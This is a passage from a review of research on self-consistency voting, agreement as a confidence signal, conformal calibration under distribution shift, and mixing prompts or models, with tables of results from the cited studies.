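Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons. However, a model fails on fewer problems when it reasons, so the averages with and without reasoning cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes had at least two wrong samples. Matching still rose with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems to count. Several of the differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is that they are all in the same direction.

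More matching among wrong answers should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the number of problems where voting could matter. When at least half of the samples are correct, the right answer nearly always wins, however the errors are spread. With reasoning, the share of problems below that level fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Even the lower figure overstates how many problems voting can affect, because it includes those with no correct sample.

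The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Averaged over all eight combinations of model and mode, voting captured about 25% of the headroom both with and without reasoning. The gain in percentage points was about three times as large without reasoning (3.5 against 1.1), but only because those models started further from 100%. On the other four benchmarks, voting captured 16% of the headroom with reasoning and 9% without. These averages include the models from other families, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that difference.

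Weaker evidence suggests that matching errors do some harm. When between one and three of eight samples were correct, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the other models. The difference could be chance, because the reasoning models had few problems in that range.

### Why agreement was less informative on the other benchmarks

Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones very well on MATH-500 and less well elsewhere. The table gives agreement's AUROC for the paired Qwen3 models.

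| Model | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning | 0.918 | 0.805 |
| 8B, no reasoning | 0.952 | 0.869 |
| 32B, reasoning | 0.939 | 0.830 |
| 32B, no reasoning | 0.956 | 0.893 |

Althoubi calls the other four benchmarks "out-of-domain" because the study fit its confidence signals only on MATH-500. But they may not be a distribution shift for the models, whose training may have included similar problems. Agreement is a count that needs no fitting, so its lower AUROC must come from differences between the benchmarks.

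One such difference is guessing. No score based on a model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its usable answers right on GPQA-Diamond, where c is 25%. By this formula, only 18% of its answers were right without guessing, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. This puts the AUROC ceiling at 0.735, so its agreement AUROC of 0.605 is closer to the best achievable score than it seems. Guessing doesn't fully explain the low AUROCs, since all sixteen multiple-choice results were at least 0.09 below their ceilings.

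Althoubi also tested whether weighting the samples by other signals could improve the vote. Six methods each used one signal, such as the length of the answer or the probability of its tokens, and a seventh used a combination fitted on MATH-500. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement over a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Weighting changed the answer in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those.

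The fitted combination did not transfer either. On the four benchmarks it was not fitted on, its AUROC was on average 0.0003 below that of agreement alone. A signal's meaning could even reverse within one model. Other signals being equal, a higher probability for the 8-billion-parameter model's final answer meant the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A plausible reason is that the chain of reasoning has already settled the answer before the model states it, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly the model has committed to it.

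### Most questions lose, but the average rises

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports how voting affects small models without long reasoning. Its author drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of one sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

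Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the gains on the other questions can outweigh the losses. Suppose a model solves six of ten questions 10% of the time and the other four 60% of the time, for an average of 30%. If voting over many samples lowers accuracy to 0% on the six and raises it to 100% on the four, the average rises to 40%.

With four options, the possible gains are also larger than the possible losses. If the most common answer is wrong, the right one has less than 50% of the samples, so the loss is under 50 points. The right answer can be the most common with just over 25% of the samples, so a gain can approach 75 points. The largest losses for the two models were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70, all within these limits.

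Someone who knew which questions voting would hurt could take one sample for those and vote on the rest. Choosing the best number of samples for each question in hindsight gave 48.6% accuracy for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same samples were used to choose the number and to measure accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* puts the realistic room for improvement over a single sample at 10 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

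Checking for agreement captured no more of this room for improvement than ordinary voting did. One rule drew eight samples, returned the most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% and 31.2%, almost the same as always voting over 64, while using 63% and 71% as many samples. As in Ding's results, checking for agreement reduced computation but did not improve accuracy. The next table shows why.

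| Agreement over all samples | Qwen2.5-7B: vote correct | Llama-3-8B: vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

When agreement was high, Qwen's answers were right about half the time. High agreement was not a useful sign of a correct answer for Llama, though only 35 questions were in its top row and the model's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

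The study tried two further signals, the first of which was average uncertainty per token. This was uninformative because responses averaged 602 tokens and only one was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was. The second was the probability of the answer token, but even in samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen typically gave its chosen answer at least 780 million times the probability of the next option.

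Across the whole benchmark, these probabilities exceeded a high threshold slightly more often for correct samples (82.0%) than for incorrect ones (76.2%). But among samples for the same question, correct ones were no more likely to exceed it. A score can therefore identify questions a model tends to get right without helping to choose between conflicting answers to the same question.

The benchmark consists of difficult science questions, but nobody chose them for their distance from these models' training data. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

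### The same error in every sample

In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and compared them with the model's greedy answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 responses had the same meaning and were wrong. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' mistakes.

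Tan and colleagues tested how well agreement detects errors using semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied across samples and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The 0.46 follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. If the samples agree perfectly on every wrong answer, a right answer can at best tie with it, so AUROC can't exceed 0.5, except slightly if the samples are redrawn.

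Methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.76 for varying errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones. A small network trained to read the model's internal activations scored 0.92 and 0.79. When it was trained on general trivia instead of science questions, it scored 0.91 and 0.73. The change of subject therefore lowered its AUROC by 0.01 for varying errors and 0.06 for self-consistent ones, which were already harder to detect.

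*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found something similar among answers that two open models gave with at least 95% confidence. Agreement over ten samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Other signals did better, but using them to abstain on the least certain fifth of the answers raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

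Independent samples can all give the same wrong answer if the model consistently favors it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how often a model gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement in votes that chose a wrong answer.

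For the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond but only 59–78% on AIME. The remainder may arise because the course participants wrote their own prompts. If each prompt favours a different wrong answer, samples within one run will agree more than the overall frequencies predict.

### Abstaining after a known shift

The most direct test of agreement under distribution shift used a narrow task. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to pick out the names of people, organisations and places in company filings, then tested them on more filings, financial news and tweets about general topics. They measured agreement as the share of five samples that contained a given name with the right label. The table shows how well this measure worked for the 0.5-billion-parameter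 model.

| Test text | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of the output's probability | Correct extractions, before and after dropping the fifth with least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 0.69 | 0.84 | 40.5% → 47.7% |
| News | 0.67 | 0.66 | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| Tweets | 0.68 | 0.63 | 30.8% → 35.5% |

Agreement among samples was a mediocre signal of correctness on familiar text, but it was hardly any worse on unfamiliar text. The probability of the whole output was a better signal on familiar text but lost that advantage on unfamiliar text. Most of the output was fixed formatting, which the model produced with near certainty on any text.

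The steady AUROC does not show that, on both news and tweets, the names with the highest agreement were correct less often than the general trend implied. Zheng and colleagues found that the model kept labelling prominent capitalised words in tweets as people or organisations in all five samples. A rule that accepts only unanimous answers would let these errors through.

Abstaining on whole sentences became much less useful as the text became less familiar. The best signal for deciding when to abstain was the probability of the words in each name. On filings, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest scores cut the share of answered sentences containing an error from 34.3% to under 2%. On news, the share fell from 58.8% to roughly 15–25% when the model answered few sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the signals could be used to pick out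 a reliable subset of useful size. Zheng and colleagues suggest checking first whether a text is too unfamiliar and sending such texts to a person, but they did not build that check. Larger models might also behave differently.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

A threshold such as 80% agreement comes with no promise about accuracy. Conformal calibration provides one by using questions with known answers to decide how many candidate answers to return. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, applies it to votes:

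1. Draw several samples for each of n calibration questions and rank the answers by frequency.
2. Record the rank of the right answer to each question, counting it as infinite if it never appears.
3. For a 90% target, sort these ranks and take the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Call it M.
4. For each new question, return the M most frequent answers.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions. The right answer ranks first on 80 of them, second on 12, and lower or nowhere on 7. When these ranks are sorted from best to worst, the 90th is 2, so the system returns the top two answers to each new question. This set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. (Papers call this "coverage", but they also use that word for something different, the chance that at least one sample is correct.) If the right answer never appeared for the last 7 questions, no set of sampled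 answers could meet a 95% target.

The guarantee holds even if the model's most common answer is often wrong. When that happens on calibration questions, the right answer ranks lower, so the system has to return more candidates. Mouzouni measures this with a "reliability level", the number of calibration questions on which the right answer ranks first, divided by n + 1. It is 80% in the example. It was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K and 66.5% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

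The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each question. A variant of the method adds answers to the set until their combined share of the votes reaches a calibrated level, so the set is larger when the votes are spread out. But if all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the set contains only that answer.

Abstention has a similar limit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that conformal methods for abstaining control the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, not the share of released answers that are wrong. If a system answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong, it releases wrong answers to only 10% of all questions, but users can't trust the answers they receive.

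The guarantee also requires the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. A distribution shift generally breaks this condition. If the right answer is among the top two for only 60% of the shifted questions, the sets in the example will contain it 60% of the time rather than the stated 90%. Recalibrating on labelled questions from the new source restores the guarantee. Another remedy is to give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but this requires estimating how much more or less common each kind of question has become.

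### When the questions stay the same but the settings change

The guarantee can fail even when the questions are familiar. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small models at one temperature and numerical precision and then ran them at another. Precision is the number of bits used to store each model weight, which operators often reduce to save memory. They tested four temperatures and three levels of precision. The prediction sets contained every option whose probability passed a calibrated threshold.

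On MMLU-Pro, the models ran at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5, and the target was for the sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time when the calibration used the same settings. When it used the other eleven combinations of settings, the average was 63.9%, and the worst combination gave 50.8%.

A small calculation shows how temperature can do this. Suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the second is right. Its probability is 31% at temperature 2 and 12% at temperature 0.5. If calibration at temperature 2 produces a rule that includes every option above 20%, the set includes the right answer at temperature 2 but not at 0.5, even though the model's knowledge and its ranking of the options haven't changed.

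Precision also had a separate effect, and the effect of each setting varied between tests. On some tests, a mismatch in settings made the sets contain the right answer more often than intended. Calibrating separately for every combination of settings and using the most cautious threshold restored the intended 90% rate in nearly all cases, but made the sets larger.

Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test votes. Ranks should be less sensitive to temperature than probabilities are, since the three options above keep the same order at both temperatures. But a lower temperature makes less common answers harder to find. In this example, ten samples would include the right answer 97% of the time at temperature 2 and 71% of the time at 0.5. In longer answers, temperature also affects the reasoning, which could change the order. Users of commercial models may be unable to check for this if the provider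 controls these settings.

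## Do varied prompts or several models work better than drawing again?

Rephrasing a question or asking several models can correct some mistakes that one model repeats in every sample. But the measured gains are small, and mixtures of models have usually done no better than their best member. No experiment appears to have compared these methods with plain repeated sampling under a stated distribution shift and with equal total compute.

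### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Suppose the true answer to a question is 1,000 and a model's estimates scatter around 30,000. Averaging many of them removes the scatter but still gives about 30,000. If a second model's estimates centre on 100, the two errors partly cancel, and an average on a logarithmic scale gives about 1,700. If the second model's estimates centre on 50,000 instead, mixing the models doesn't help.

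Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this effect with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

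error = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error that all its answers to one question have in common, and u is random. If c has variance A across questions and u has average variance B, the expected squared error of an average of N answers is

μ² + A + B/N.

Drawing more answers shrinks only the last term.

The correlation between the errors of two draws from one model is A/(A + B), which had a median of 0.906. By the effective-sample formula used earlier for benchmark scores, thirty draws are then equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent draws. For draws from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so thirty such draws are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Unlike a vote, an average of numbers can't overcome this limit, because it includes all of the shared error c.

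Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the answers to each question had been equally far from the truth but equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers about four times as spread out but changed the error of a ten-answer average by only about 1%.

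### What mixing models gained

Fortuna and Bertalanič also averaged one answer from each of five similarly accurate models. The error was 6.6% lower than the average for five answers from one of those models, but not clearly lower than the error of the best of the five on its own. They also tried all 4,928 mixtures of two to five of the 15 models, again with five answers each, and none significantly beat five answers from the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b.

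Among the five-model mixtures, error depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how similar their errors were (−0.10). Adding a weaker model for variety therefore usually makes the mixture worse. But someone with an unfamiliar kind of question may not know which model is best, so the 6.6% gain over an average member is the more relevant figure for them.

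The models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and mixing models can't cancel an error they all make in the same direction.

Models also share errors on multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 99% of the time.

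*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit for questions with two possible answers. In its simplest case, each model has a hidden score on each question, the scores of any two models have correlation ρ, and a model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If every model is right with probability α, the error rate of an ever larger panel approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

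where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α at 70%, the limit is 5% for ρ = 0.1, 20% for ρ = 0.4 and 28% for ρ = 0.8.

Choosing models from different developers may not make their errors much less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap in errors between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. In the Fermi study, however, models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

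### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often use a panel of language models to grade answers, expecting the members' mistakes to cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on four tasks, with 1,000 items per task. In two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two responses.

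| Task | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the equivalent number of independent votes almost unchanged, while asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped.

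A judge picks from a few labels, so its wrong verdicts can't vary as much as wrong answers to an open question such as a mathematics problem. The right label can also be a matter of opinion. On the first three tasks, the label counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. Only RewardBench involved grading responses, and it had the fewest effective votes.

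### Rephrasing, strategies and languages

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than running a second model, but it helps only if the wording was causing the mistake. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) compared several ways of adding variety on six benchmarks, using 400 questions from each and mainly Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Voting over answers to paraphrased prompts beat a single answer by 1.8 points on average, and beat voting over repeated draws on five of the six benchmarks.

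More disagreement did not mean a larger gain. Adding typing errors made the answers disagree on 37.8% of questions, compared with 27.4% for paraphrases and 22.8% for repeated draws. But adding typing errors gained only 1.2 points. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that variation helps when it preserves the question's meaning.

Telling the model to use different strategies did not help on harder problems. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level problems. When every attempt used the same prompt, a weighted vote on the answers was correct for an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three mixtures of prompts, which included instructions such as "work backwards" or "try small cases first", it was correct for 40, 40 and 38. These differences are within the usual variation between runs.

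Nitarach's explanation is that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, because all 19 estimates of the correlation were negative. But the formula used for these estimates gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts whatever the answers are, which is −0.143 for eight attempts. The estimates therefore don't support the explanation, though the scores are still evidence against mixing prompts on these problems.

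Translating the question adds more variety than paraphrasing it. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared four repeated draws, four English paraphrases and four languages on graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives coverage, then the accuracy of a vote, averaged over possible sets of four.

| Model | Repeated draws | Paraphrases | Four languages |
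|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9%, 53.6% | 66.7%, 52.8% | 70.0%, 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4%, 49.8% | 68.7%, 51.6% | 70.2%, 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3%, 62.9% | 71.1%, 59.9% | 75.5%, 60.0% |

Prompting in four languages gave the highest coverage for every model, but voting over those answers was less accurate than voting over repeated draws. Some of the extra coverage may be luck, since four random guesses among the four options would include the correct answer for 68% of the questions.

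### When every sample means the same thing

Open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, have no final answer to count. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) instead grouped up to 64 responses by meaning and returned the most typical response from the largest group. They tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On open-ended prompts, the method raised quality ratings from another language model by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. On 200 competition mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 59% to 67.5% with 32 samples.

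The responses in the open-ended vote varied little. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", the model opened every response the same way, and 98% of the responses fell into one group. In a separate test with eight samples per prompt, the largest group typically held 97% of the responses from the Qwen model trained to follow instructions, but only 38% of those from its base version. Instruction training probably caused much of this narrowing, though the two versions also differ in ability. The grouping method may also exaggerate the narrowing, because it can count responses with the same structure but different details as the same.

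Raising the temperature to 1.5 restored some variety but lowered the quality of a single response by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 of that. Changing the language the model reasons in seems to reduce quality less. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason in one of 14 languages other than English but respond in English. The share of distinct responses among 15 samples rose from 29% to 36% on average, while rated quality fell by only one point out of 100. They did not test whether voting or a scorer could make use of the added variety.

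A scorer can use more information than a vote here, since it can rate a well-written response above a poorly written one with the same meaning. That may be why Gupta and Srikumar's reward model found better responses to open-ended prompts.

### Using disagreement to choose a method

Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, use disagreement to decide what to do next:

1. Draw two answers, and stop if they match.
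2. Otherwise draw two more. If those match, take a vote over all four.
3. If they differ too, have the model rewrite the question more briefly, then answer the new version once.

This method takes at most six generations per question. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.3% with one answer, 68.9% with a six-sample vote and 75.8% with this method. It used about 40–60% of the six-generation budget on two of the benchmarks and about 70% on the harder AIME.

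The next table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, according to how the first four answers compared.

| First four answers | One answer | Vote | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two match | 63.4% | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| Only the second two match | 11.1% | 44.8% | 38.1% |
| Neither pair matches | 4.1% | 4.1% | 27.8% |

Rewriting the question helped most where voting failed, but these figures may be unreliable. Weighted by each group's share of the problems, they imply an overall accuracy of about 49% for the method, while the paper reports 61.9%. A new answer to the original question might also have beaten the 4.1% in the last row, since the answers used to define that group already differed from each other.

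Part of the gain probably came from using fewer tokens. The main test limited the model to about 8,000 tokens, and a shorter question can lead to shorter reasoning. When Lin and colleagues doubled the limit, a single answer scored 76.2%, slightly more than the full method had scored under the original limit. The method's lead over a six-sample vote fell from 6.9 points to 4.2.

Rewriting can also remove information. One problem gave the membership of two clubs and asked how likely a footballer was to play table tennis as well. The model's shorter version left out all the numbers, and its answer changed from the correct 0.8 to one third. The method also doesn't protect against two matching wrong answers, because it stops as soon as the first two agree.

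Other methods keep the same prompt and vary only the number of samples. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) describes a method that estimates each question's difficulty from signals such as its length and mathematical symbols, then draws up to eight samples. On competition mathematics, the method used 14.5% fewer samples with Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. On school word problems, it used 3.9% fewer samples, with almost no change in accuracy. Rules like these could fail under distribution shift, because a short, plainly worded question can still be unfamiliar to the model.

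### The missing test under shift

The multilingual part of Kozodoi and colleagues' study, which used general-knowledge questions translated into 14 languages, comes closest to testing varied prompts under distribution shift. Voting over paraphrases beat voting over repeated draws by 1.50 percentage points, or six questions out of 400. The lead was almost the same on English mathematics problems, at 1.52 points, so there is no sign that paraphrasing helps more in other languages. The two methods did not use exactly the same amount of compute, because paraphrasing needs an extra call and the number of samples was chosen separately for each method.

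Rewriting can also aim to reduce the distribution shift. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which a language model sees examples of familiar inputs and rewrites each unfamiliar one in their style. A fair test would compare this method with drawing extra samples using the same number of tokens, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

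Until such tests exist, the likely uses of each kind of variety under shift are inferences from the results on ordinary benchmarks.

| Source of variety | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing again | Slips that differ between samples | A wrong answer that the model favours |
| Rephrasing | Misreadings caused by the wording | Missing knowledge, or conditions lost in the rewrite |
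| Another language | Failures specific to one language | A vote that still favours a wrong answer |
| Another model | Gaps and habits specific to one model | Errors that most of the models share |

Another model is the only source in the table that can add a fact the first model never learned, for instance because the second model's training data ended later. But if only one model in a panel of five knows the fact and the other four make the same wrong guess, the vote will still be wrong.
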